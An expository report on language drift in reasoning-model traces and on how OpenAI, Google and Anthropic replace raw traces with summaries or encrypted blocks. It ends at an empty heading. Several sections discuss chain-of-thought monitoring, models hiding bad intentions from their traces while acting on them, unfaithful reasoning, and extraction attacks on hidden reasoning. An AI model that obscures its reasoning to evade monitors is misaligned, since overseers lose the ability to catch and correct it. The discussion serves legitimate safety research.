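# Hidden reasoning traces and the study of language drift in AI models

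## What reasoning traces are and what a study of drift needs

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Language drift is a shift in the words, grammar or meanings of a model's traces away from ordinary human language over the course of training. Drift matters mainly for safety. Developers and outside researchers read traces, or have other models read them, for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and they lose that check if the traces stop making sense. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, show users summaries of the traces or nothing, so people outside these companies can seldom tell whether drift is happening, how fast, or in which models.

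### From prompt to trace to answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model given a mathematics problem first generates its trace, then an answer that depends on the trace. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why hard problems need this text. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which compute each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the finished token. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can perform must therefore use the written text as working memory.

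A reasoning trace can serve as working memory without being in good English. Korbak and colleagues grant that a model could give its tokens meanings that no human could decode. They think current models mostly don't, because models first learn from a vast body of human writing and so have a strong tendency to use words in their traces as people do. Later training may weaken this tendency.

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model problems with checkable answers, a program marks the final answers, and training makes whatever led to the correct ones more likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write down what this training maximises. For a prompt x with correct answer y, it is the probability that the model ends at y, summed over every trace z that it might write on the way:

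π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Here π(z | x) is the probability that the model writes trace z, and π(y | x, z) is the probability that it then gives the right answer. The wording of z affects the reward only through its effect on the answer, so two models that reach the right answer equally often get the same reward, even if one writes textbook prose and the other writes something close to private shorthand. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce example traces along with their answers, which penalizes departures from the wording of the examples. Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised fine-tuning puts an upper limit on drift, while outcome-based reward does not.

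The wording of a trace is free to change, but it will not necessarily do so. Other pressures also affect the trace, some of them by accident. If a developer also trains the final answers to look good to a model of human preferences, that training can affect the trace too, since largely the same parameters produce both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a second effect. A safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the trace that came before it. Both effects push the trace towards presentable text, which may not be honest. Some training settings seem to push the other way. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from autumn 2025, researchers trained small reasoning models on mathematics under various settings. Several set-ups, especially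 those that made the choice of tokens more random, produced high accuracy together with nonsensical tokens in the traces. Theory and small experiments therefore establish that drift can happen, but only measurement can show whether it has happened in a particular commercial model.

### What counts as drift

One of Sullivan and Koller's examples comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that they trained on school arithmetic. In the problem, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. After outcome-based training, the model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount, and correctly concluded that the grooming costs $70. The problem gives no price for the dog. Every word in the trace is common English, but "the cost of the dog" now means the cost of grooming it. This drift is mild. The experiments covered only models of 1 to 1.5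 billion parameters, and Sullivan and Koller concede that none of their traces became as illegible as some from frontier models.

Unfaithfulness is a separate fault, in which the trace does not reflect the reasoning that produced the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes gave coherent arguments for "Yes" both times. Such arguments can be in good English, with no drift. Strange text, on the other hand, may help a model reach its answer. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that accuracy dropped heavily when models had to answer using only the legible parts of their traces. The study also found no real correlation between illegibility and performance across many answers to the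 same question, so the strange text may be useful without being any better than plain text.

A trace can also be brief without drifting. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 3 and 4, and whose whole trace is "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." They give it full marks for legibility but half marks for coverage, their term for whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. Brevity and drift can be hard to separate in practice, because a model under pressure to be brief may drop articles and verbs as well as steps, which changes its grammar.

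Switching between human languages is hard to score. Emmons and colleagues also imagine a complete solution to the triangle problem in German, in response to an English prompt, and they give it zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. They chose this strict rule because an unexpected switch is an anomaly that a monitor should flag. But a German reader could easily read the text, and Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people mix languages all the time, which makes it unclear how much language mixing counts as drift in their sense. It seems best to count switches separately, because otherwise a model that starts reasoning in fluent Chinese gets the same score as one that writes gibberish.

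### What an outsider may receive

A developer can hand over a model's reasoning in four forms.

- A raw trace is the text word for word as the model generated it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can have this. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how services that host the company's open-weight gpt-oss models should return the raw trace, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer it.
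- A reasoning summary is a shorter text, usually by a second model, that takes the trace's place. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason why users of models such as o3 see reasoning only in this form.
- An encrypted block contains the reasoning in a form that the customer can store and send back, so that the model can pick up its earlier reasoning in the next turn, but cannot read. In the documentation of Anthropic this is the "signature" field, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning.
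- The customer may also get nothing. Anthropic has an "omitted" setting that returns no summary. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply on the company's behalf called missing summaries "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request gives the model tools.

These forms can arrive together. A single block from Anthropic may contain both a readable summary and the encrypted original trace, and a customer who sees fluent text in a field named "thinking" could easily mistake the summary for the trace.

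### Two simple measures

The frequency ratio compares how often a word occurs in traces with how often it occurs in some reference text:

ratio = (occurrences per million words of trace) ÷ (occurrences per million words of reference text)

If a word appears 60 times per million words in the traces and 3 times per million in a reference text, its frequency ratio is 20. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of reference text. Compared with newspapers, any competent mathematics would seem to have drifted towards "lemma" and "hence", so human solutions to similar problems, or traces from an earlier version of the model, make a fairer comparison. The ratio is easy to compute, requires no judge, and identifies particular words, which suits cases like the unusual vocabulary that outside evaluators saw in OpenAI's o3. It misses changes in grammar, as well as changes in a word's meaning when its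 frequency stays the same.

A legibility score detects more, but it depends on somebody's judgement. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a scale from 0 to 4. Gibberish gets 0, text with a few intelligible scraps gets 1, a trace that makes sense only in parts gets 2, one with an occasional phrase that is hard to understand gets 3, and one that is easy to follow throughout gets 4. The score does not measure the quality of the reasoning, so a confused trace full of wrong turns can get a 4 if a reader can follow it. A language model does the grading because nobody can read thousands of traces. To check the grader, the researchers spoiled good traces, for instance by encoding them, rewriting them in a fictional language, or swapping words for nonsense while keeping the grammar. Legibility scores fell from nearly full marks to between zero and half marks.

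That is decent evidence that the grader notices gross damage, but weaker evidence that it would notice slow, natural drift. The paper also warns that traces might become illegible outside benchmarks in ways not yet known. The choice of grader also affects the result. Traces from Qwen3 235B, an open-weight Chinese model, averaged 97.3% of full marks when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them and 93.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A researcher who changed graders between two versions of a model could report a decline of that size where there was none.

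Other researchers replace the grader's opinion with a test. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, judge the legibility of a stronger model's trace by whether weaker models can use it. Sullivan and Koller cut traces off at ten points and had three small models guess, from the fragment alone, the answer each trace would reach. The results of such tests are harder to dispute than a grade, but they measure legibility to a machine, which may cope with text that a person can't.

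### Five requirements

To establish whether a model's traces have drifted, a researcher needs verbatim text, certainty that it is verbatim, the same prompts run on successive versions of the model, enough traces from hard tasks, and permission to publish.

A study of drift needs verbatim text because both measures deal with the actual words. A summary has the vocabulary and grammar of the model that wrote it, so a smooth summary may represent a smooth trace or a garbled one. Emmons and colleagues therefore scored internal traces, which restricted them to two of Google's own models and three open-weight ones.

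A researcher also has to know that the text is verbatim, because the same interface can return different kinds of text for different models. According to the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and the Claude 4 models returned summaries. Someone who compared the two without knowing this might well have concluded that the reasoning of Anthropic's models had become tidier.

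Even genuine raw text depends on who is running the model. Jose had found that R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, often wrote illegible traces. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the experiment that changed only the company hosting the model. Average illegibility fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original results 29.4% of examples had scored above 7, and in the rerun none scored above 5. Emmons and colleagues gave R1 99.2% of full marks for legibility on problems that it solved. Nobody has fully explained the gap, but much of the illegibility attributed to R1 may have come from one company's servers. A drift study therefore needs to record the host and settings as well as the model's name.

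A study of drift has to compare successive versions of a model, because an odd style in a single version might have been there from the start. The versions also have to get the same prompts. Word frequencies depend on the subject matter, and Jose found that legibility falls as questions get harder, so a newer model given harder questions would look worse even if its language had not changed. Ideally, the comparison would use checkpoints, the saved states of one model during training. Outsiders usually get only finished releases, which may differ in their data and design as well as in the amount of reinforcement learning. A clear difference between two releases would therefore show that the traces had changed, but not why.

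The tasks should be hard because, as Emmons and colleagues argue, if a model can find the answer without writing anything down, its trace may be a justification after the fact, with little connection to the computation. They also keep only traces that end in a correct answer, since a model tends to write confused text when a problem is too hard for it, and the score would then reflect ability. This filter complicates comparisons over time because a better model solves more problems, so its remaining traces include some from harder problems. Comparing only the problems that both versions solve would address this.

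The number of traces a study needs depends on how rare the symptom is. If a word occurs twice per million words in ordinary text, a single appearance in 50,000 words of trace gives a rate of 20 per million, which is ten times the ordinary rate but could be chance. Averages can also hide rare symptoms, because a mean readability score can be near the maximum even when a small share of traces are unreadable.

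Permission to publish is easy to overlook, but without it a researcher who meets every other requirement still can't show anyone the result. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that third parties cannot reproduce a developer's legibility scores without the traces. They also cite the evaluator METR, a non-profit that has seen raw traces from several developers "under agreed terms". Developers have reasons to set terms, because competitors could train their own models on published traces, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. It might be enough for a study to publish word counts, scores and selected excerpts, but it needs to publish something that others can check. The doubt about R1 emerged because someone else could run Jose's code on a model with public weights.

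## OpenAI and Google: summaries in place of raw reasoning

Customers of OpenAI and Google cannot run an experiment like Jose's on the companies' commercial models, because neither company now shows them raw traces. OpenAI has withheld the traces since it released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Google let developers read Gemini's traces until May 2025, when it replaced them with summaries. OpenAI also gave a safety argument for secrecy, which is directly relevant to drift because it concerns what keeps a trace informative.

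### OpenAI's reasons for hiding traces

OpenAI explained why it hid o1's raw reasoning traces in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced the model. It had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace, but it explained only the last. The company hoped to read traces for signs that a model was, for instance, manipulating a user. That works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI concluded that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" into the trace. Without that training, a trace may contain unacceptable material, and OpenAI did not want to show users an "unaligned" trace. It acknowledged that hiding traces had disadvantages. To partly make up for them, it would teach the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer, and users of the o1 models would see a model-written summary.

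OpenAI did not say what it meant by competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024), a software developer who disliked the policy, took the phrase to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. The summaries appeared in ChatGPT, but developers who used o1 through the API (the interface that lets other programs call the model) saw none of the trace and still paid for every token of it.

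Another passage of the announcement is hard to reconcile with the promise to leave traces untrained. OpenAI reported that integrating its policies for model behaviour into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach a model human values. If it did this through training, it trained the trace for policy in some sense. Perhaps it taught o1 to recall the relevant rules while reasoning but did not reward or penalise the rest of the trace, which would leave the model free to write down a bad intention.

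OpenAI published o1-preview's chain of thought on several difficult problems, including a crossword and a chemistry calculation. These examples give some idea of the model's style in September 2024. But OpenAI chose them, and there are far too few to estimate how often the model used an unusual word or to tell whether a small share of traces were unreadable.

In a blog post two days after o1's launch, Solmaz (2024) wrote that OpenAI threatened to remove people's access if they tried to make the model reveal its inner monologue. Solmaz saw only business reasons for the secrecy. The threat discouraged the most obvious way of collecting traces, which is to ask the model for them repeatedly. Even if a researcher ignored the threat, the model might have paraphrased its reasoning instead of repeating it exactly.

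### What OpenAI returns in late 2026

In February 2025, OpenAI began to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning, but it did not publish the raw traces. According to the news report *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025), the earlier summaries had sometimes been wrong, and many researchers preferred the approach of DeepSeek, whose R1 model showed its full reasoning. In its guide to the open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI wrote that its hosted models would not offer raw traces "for the time being".

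OpenAI and Google still do not offer raw reasoning. A June 2026 copy of *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's main developer guide on the subject, confirms that the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens. Developers can request a summary, but may first have to verify their organisation's identity. Without that request, the response includes only a count of the reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer cannot read about 86% of the output they pay for.

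The guide also includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" In the summary, the model seems to consider mentioning the history, art and culture of Paris, to add "just a hint of that charm", before it decides to be brief. The answer is a single sentence. The customer can't tell whether the model really considered adding these details or the summarizer embellished a trace of a few words.

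OpenAI also uses different summarizers for different models and changes them from time to time. Its computer-use model has a "concise" summarizer, and o4-mini has a "detailed" one. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf described an improved summary system for the GPT-5 models, which the company planned to extend to the older o3 and o3-pro. Under that plan, the style of o3's summaries could change without any change to o3 itself.

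Secrecy also creates a practical problem for developers, who cannot send back a trace they never received. In a long conversation, they depend on OpenAI's newer interface, which stores the reasoning or returns it as an encrypted block. Goedecke, a developer who sees nothing wrong with keeping traces secret, complains that OpenAI advertises this interface as simpler when it is a workaround for the company's own decision to hide them.

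At the end of October 2026, OpenAI still offered optional summaries and no raw traces, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. In November OpenAI tightened its protections. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety, because others could use them to train their own models. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The API also now discards hidden reasoning if someone edits an earlier message in the conversation. O'Shei objects that a trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, so hiding it lets a bad process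 run for longer.

OpenAI's public reasons for hiding reasoning traces have shifted. In 2024 it openly cited competitive advantage but focused mostly on monitoring. In 2026 it puts more weight on what other people might build with the traces. OpenAI could abandon its hope of monitoring traces and still have this newer reason to hide them.

### Google takes away what developers could read

Google was more open at first. AI Studio, its website for trying out Gemini models, showed the models' raw thoughts (Google's word for traces). On the first day of Google's I/O conference in May 2025, developers found summaries instead. One developer started the forum thread *Massive Regression*, whose first post drew 107 likes. A Google employee confirmed the change and asked what people had used the raw thoughts for.

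Most answers were about debugging. Developers had used the traces to see where Gemini misread an instruction so they could rewrite the prompt, and now they had to guess. One had used the traces to decide which parts of a long conversation to delete, because they showed where the model had repeated itself without making progress. The same person pointed out that customers could no longer check the number of tokens on their bills. Several people said the traces were more candid than the answers. For example, a trace might include a judgment that the user was clearly wrong, followed by a plan to be polite about it. A later poster in *Massive Regression* complained that some summaries contained plainly wrong information and had stopped reading them.

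These were committed users who had lost something they liked, so the thread can't show what most customers wanted. But it shows that people outside Google were reading raw traces closely and regularly, and they might have noticed a change in language.

Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in *Massive Regression*. He accepted that raw thoughts had clear value. He said Google had switched them off in the API months earlier but kept them in AI Studio for developers, so the summaries were a step forward for API users. In the Gemini app, he said, very few people read the thoughts, and summaries made the product better. He called the summary "purely cosmetic" because the system returned it after the fact and the model still reasoned with its full thoughts. He said bringing raw thoughts back to AI Studio was "something we can explore", and he could imagine them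 becoming "a critical requirement" for all AI systems in the long run.

Kilpatrick's reply explains the decision for the app but not for AI Studio, where he said developers had a good use for raw thoughts. In *Massive Regression*, a product manager for the Gemini API added that teams sometimes have to weigh many pros and cons, but did not list them, and promised early notice of future changes. One user suspected that Google wanted to stop competitors from training on the traces. This is plausible because OpenAI had already named competitive advantage as a factor, but Google's staff did not confirm it in their replies.

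Google's documentation gives no sign that raw thoughts have returned. According to a May 2026 copy of Google's *Gemini thinking*, the API always returns an encrypted signature for each step of thinking, and sometimes a summary. Google charges for the full thoughts "despite only the summary being output from the API". An August 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Thinking* says in one sentence that users of Agent Studio, a similar tool for business customers, can view "the full thinking process", but its detailed instructions offer only a panel with the "summarized thought process". The first phrase is probably loose wording, but anyone who took it literally would think they were collecting raw traces.

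### Comparing Gemini versions after May 2025

Until the change, an outsider could have studied drift in Gemini by giving the same hard problems to successive versions in AI Studio and saving the traces. The API did not return raw thoughts, so they would have had to use the website, which limits the sample size. A few hundred traces would still have been enough to spot a common new word or a decline in grammar. A researcher who did this in April 2025 now has a baseline but no raw traces from later versions to compare with it.

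Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May, and users complained that it did worse on certain tasks. When Google replaced the raw traces with summaries later that month, some thought the answers had deteriorated again. Kilpatrick replied that the summaries did not affect the model, and he was probably right. But outsiders could no longer see the raw traces, which would have been their best evidence of whether the model's reasoning had changed.

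Summaries cannot continue a series of word frequencies measured in raw traces. Suppose a word appears 60 times per million words in the saved traces and 5 times per million in the summaries of a later Gemini model. The later model may have nearly stopped using the word, or it may use the word as often as before while the summarizer replaces it with a more common one. A larger sample of summaries would make the frequency estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

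Some of Google's summaries also look very much like raw thinking. Google Cloud's documentation gives an example of a thought summary for the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0. It includes the line "My gut tells me to try factoring", a "Bingo" when the right pair of numbers turns up, and checks of the result by three other methods. In Firebase, another of its services, Google describes summaries as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". A researcher who counted words in these summaries might report that Gemini reasons in a chatty style, when the chattiness could come entirely from the summarizing process.

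Summaries are also sometimes missing. Google warns developers that this may happen if the request was simple or if the thought was an image. A developer wrote in the thread *Missing Gemini thought summaries* that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had suddenly stopped returning summaries for requests that used to return them. In the 2025 thread, a user reported that the thinking often vanished in conversations in Chinese. If that happened often, it would be a particular problem for studying drift, since switching between languages is one of the symptoms to look for.

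Researchers inside Google could continue the series, as Emmons and colleagues did when they studied the internal traces of two Gemini models. The public could no longer make the same comparison or check the one made at Google.

### Does hiding traces protect them?

OpenAI's argument for secrecy can be expanded as follows. If the public can read traces, an offensive or embarrassing one harms the developer, who will then be tempted to train the model to write more acceptable traces. A model trained this way may leave a bad intention out of its trace and still act on it, which makes the trace less useful for monitoring. Keeping traces private reduces the pressure to train the model this way.

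OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone, which is a good reason to want informative traces. The danger of training for appearance is also credible. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, discussed in the previous section, describes how rewarding only the answer can still push the trace towards presentable text. Hiding the trace therefore offers only limited protection, because customers always see the answer. A developer always has a reason to make the answer look good, and some of that training can affect the trace however well it is hidden.

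The claim that publication leads to cosmetic training is weaker. DeepSeek published R1's traces, and they did not become noticeably polished. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, complained in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. Users in Google's forum valued the raw thoughts for lacking the politeness of the answers, so these users were pushing for candour. But developers hunting for bugs are an unusual audience. A newspaper that found an ugly sentence in a trace would put a different kind of pressure on a company, and OpenAI had many more ordinary users in 2024 than DeepSeek did when it released R1.

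Hiding traces from customers also did not stop OpenAI from accidentally grading them during reinforcement learning, which it had said in 2024 it must not do. After discovering the error, OpenAI investigated, concluded that the effects on monitorability were unlikely to be substantial, and built a system to detect such training automatically. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation outside OpenAI, found the evidence fairly reassuring. The reviewer judged that it removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. OpenAI deserves some credit for looking for the fault and publishing what it found. But the fault arose inside the training process, where it made no difference whether customers could read the traces. A rule against grading traces, enforced by software, addresses the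 danger more directly than secrecy does.

Secrecy may offer some protection, but it has two drawbacks. The first is that it removes a commercial reason to keep traces readable. Garbled traces are a product defect if customers read them, but a good summarizer can turn them into fluent English, so customers who see only summaries don't complain. On Google's forum, one user cancelled a subscription over the loss of raw thoughts, and another said that R1 had become more valuable to them than Gemini. These posts show that some customers would pay for readable traces, but not that any developer adjusted its training to please them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

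OpenAI has its own reason to keep traces readable. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are its arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, OpenAI nonetheless used a technique that made GPT-6 Astra more capable but also makes it reveal less of its thinking. Machine monitors may also be able to follow traces that have drifted too far for a person to understand.

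Hiding raw reasoning also means that fewer people can study it. Both the alarm about R1's strange traces and the later doubts about that alarm came from outsiders who could read the raw text. But the public learned about the odd vocabulary of o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, only because a few outside evaluators had special access.

Kambhampati told VentureBeat that a "cynical explanation" of the policy was that OpenAI may have hidden the traces of o1 and o3 because people would notice how incoherent they were. If so, drift, or something like it, came before the secrecy and helped cause it. He presented no evidence from inside OpenAI, and the samples the company published with o1 are slight evidence against his explanation, although OpenAI could have chosen coherent ones. The public cannot rule out his explanation for models whose raw traces stay hidden.

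OpenAI's position has a deeper problem, which would remain even if everyone could read the traces. The company wants to avoid training traces for appearance, which could make them misleading, but it also needs them to stay legible. In 2024, it wrote that monitoring would work "assuming" the trace was "faithful and legible". If training does not reward the wording of a trace, nothing in the reward stops the wording from drifting, as Sullivan and Koller's analysis implies, and the trace could become unreadable. A developer could add a reward for readability, but that would also train the trace for appearance, and a model might satisfy it by writing clean text that leaves things out.

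OpenAI's recent research points to further pressures on reasoning traces that arise inside the developer, whether or not customers can read the traces. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, treats this lack of control as reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its trace at will should find it hard to deceive a monitor. In November OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Better pretraining and some changes of architecture also help models solve problems without writing a trace. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, and neither measures drift. They still expect models to become harder to monitor as the models grow more intelligent.

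On this evidence OpenAI's argument supports a rule against training traces to look good, and gives modest support to keeping them away from the general public. It gives little support to keeping them from researchers who agree to publish only scores and short excerpts, because a handful of such readers would create hardly any of the public embarrassment on which the argument depends. (The danger that others might train on the traces is a separate objection.)

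OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models knowing that anyone would be able to read their traces, and its hosted models knowing that customers would not, so it is unusually well placed to test the effect of publication. If visibility pushes developers to tidy traces, the gpt-oss traces should be more polished and less revealing than the hosted models' traces on the same problems. If developers let language drift when traces are hidden, the hosted models' traces should be harder to read. The comparison would be rough because the models differ in size and training data. Outsiders can already collect gpt-oss traces, and OpenAI could publish legibility scores for its hosted models' traces without releasing the traces themselves.

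## Anthropic: from visible reasoning to summaries and empty blocks

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model with a separate reasoning mode, and let users read the raw traces, which OpenAI had decided not to do. By November 2026 its newest models returned an empty field unless the customer asked for a summary, and no setting returned the raw trace. Anthropic made the change in steps, and some of its statements about what customers could see seem to contradict each other.

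### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw traces

Anthropic gave three reasons for showing the trace in *Claude's extended thinking*, the post that introduced the feature on 24 February 2025. Users could check answers more easily, and perhaps get better ones. Researchers could look for contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer, and Anthropic had already used such contradictions to identify possible deception. The third reason was that people often find the traces fascinating.

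Anthropic had not applied its usual character training, which gives Claude's answers their personality, to the trace. It wanted to give the model as much leeway as possible, and it warned users that the trace would sound detached and might contain wrong or half-baked ideas. OpenAI had also wanted to leave the trace free of such training, and concluded that users should not see the result. For three months, Anthropic's newest model was a counterexample to the idea that an untrained trace must be hidden. The counterexample is limited because Anthropic ruled out only character training in its post, and three months gave public pressure little time to build.

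The post also listed drawbacks. Anthropic's results suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they leave out of the trace. Attackers might study a trace to find better jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The post added, "much more speculatively", that a model that learned in training that others would see its thoughts might think in less predictable ways or hide some of them. Anthropic called the visible trace a research preview and said it would weigh the pros and cons again for later models.

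These traces were good material for a study of drift because they were verbatim, Anthropic said so, and anyone who used the model's reasoning mode could collect them. One small gap was that Anthropic encrypted any part of a trace that touched on topics such as weapons or cyber attacks in a way that could do serious harm, but it showed a notice in its place, so researchers would know that text was missing. The larger problem was that the next Claude models did not offer the same access, so researchers had nothing to compare these traces with.

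### Claude 4 and the 5% figure

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, in the same week that Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts. Anthropic told reporters that it was moving to summaries "to preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", according to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). The company explained in its announcement, *Claude 4*, that a smaller model would condense long traces. It expected to need this only about 5% of the time, because most traces were short enough to show in full.

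The system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, describes the same mechanism in more detail. Once a trace passes a certain length, the smaller model summarizes the rest, and the user sees the summary instead of the raw text. Anthropic added that users saw the vast majority of traces in full.

Anthropic gave developers a different account. An entry for 22 May in Anthropic's *Release Notes* says that Claude 4 models return a summary of the full thinking process by default. In a guide from June 2025, Anthropic contrasted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which "returns full thinking output", with the Claude 4 models, which return "summarized thinking". The statements cover different models and products:

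| What Anthropic said | Where | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The API returns the full trace | Developer guides, June 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Users see most traces in full | Launch announcement and Sonnet 4.5 system card, with no product specified | Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 |
| The API returns a summary | Developer guides from May 2025 | All Claude 4 models |
| The summary starts at the first token | Developer guide, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview |
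| The text is never the raw trace | Developer guide, November 2026 | All current models |

The second and third rows overlap, since Sonnet 4.5 is a Claude 4 model and developers reach it through the API. The rows are compatible if the feature called "summarized thinking" leaves short traces alone and condenses only the later part of long ones. An October 2025 guide supports this explanation. In it, Anthropic told developers that the first few lines of the thinking output would be "more verbose" than the rest, as they would be if the API sent raw text up to a cut-off and a summary after it.

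But the same guide warns that the number of tokens on the bill "will not match" the number in the visible text. That would be wrong for a short trace shown in full, where the two counts should be about equal. Perhaps the warning is a simplification, or perhaps the 5% figure describes Anthropic's Claude app and the API summarized more. Anthropic has not said which. A researcher who holds Claude 4 text from 2025 could compare the two counts for each trace, and should not treat the text as raw if they differ much. (A match would be good evidence but not proof, since a summary could happen to be as long as the original.)

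Even on the generous reading, 5% of traces can contain much of the text. If 95 traces have 500 tokens each and the other five have 20,000 each, the five long traces contain about 68% of the tokens. Long traces also tend to come from the hardest problems, which are the ones a study of drift needs most. Jose had found that open models' traces become less legible as questions get harder, so a sample of short Claude 4 traces could look ordinary even if the long ones did not.

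Customers paid for the full trace either way. Willison, in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, called this part of the documentation frustrating. Anthropic also reserved the right to change how it summarizes, which is a more serious problem for researchers. AWS warned in *Extended thinking*, its own guide to the Claude models, that the summarizer's prompt might change. As with OpenAI's summaries, a new style may therefore come from the summarizer rather than the reasoning model.

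### Empty by default

Until April 2026, a developer who switched on thinking in a Claude 4 model got readable thinking text by default. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, returned an empty thinking field instead, as did Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, in a copy from 23 April, gives speed as the main benefit of the empty field. The answer begins to arrive sooner because the server doesn't have to send the thinking text first, but the customer pays the same.

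This is a sensible default for automated programs that never show reasoning to anyone, and a developer could still get summaries by changing one setting. The default probably matters more for chance discoveries, because a developer who sees an empty field is less likely to notice anything odd. Some people who used Google's raw thoughts read them while fixing something else.

The change to Mythos Preview's summaries mattered more for the study of drift. Earlier Claude 4 models gave developers those more verbose opening lines, which may have been raw. Anthropic summarized Mythos Preview's traces from the first token, so even someone who asked for the readable version saw no part of the trace that might be in the model's own words.

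Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the release followed weeks of complaints that the previous model, Opus 4.6, had quietly got worse. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Some users suspected that Anthropic had scaled the model back to save computing power for Mythos, but Anthropic denied making changes to redirect computing resources to other projects. As with Gemini a year earlier, customers who suspected a change could not compare full raw traces from before and after.

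In August 2026 Anthropic added a third display setting, "updates", alongside "summarized" and "omitted". Some newer models write short progress notes for the user between tool calls, for instance to say that they have found a bug and are about to edit a file. With the new setting, Anthropic returned a readable version of these notes and left the reasoning empty. The notes aren't meant as reasoning, but under the "summarized" setting they arrive in the same kind of block as the reasoning summaries, and a program can't tell the two apart. Researchers who count words in this mixed text would partly be measuring how Claude addresses its users.

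### The documentation in November 2026

Anthropic states in *Thinking*, its main developer guide on the subject, that what customers see is "never the raw chain of thought". In the copy from 25 November, 14 of the 19 models in the guide's main table return an empty field by default. The other five, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the three 4.5 models, return summaries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is no longer in the table, was the only model whose full traces Anthropic had offered to every customer, so the public could never collect complete raw traces from two successive versions of Claude.

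The guide also shows that a summary's style reveals little. Anthropic uses the same question twice, asking for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In one sample, the thinking text begins "Use Euclidean algorithm", with no article or subject, and continues with bare equations. In the other, it begins with a full sentence, "I need to find the GCD of 1071 and 462 using the Euclidean algorithm." Someone who took the first for a raw trace might report that Claude had started to drop small words. Anthropic may have edited both samples for the guide, but researchers have also mistaken summaries in real output for raw traces.

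#### What the signature field contains

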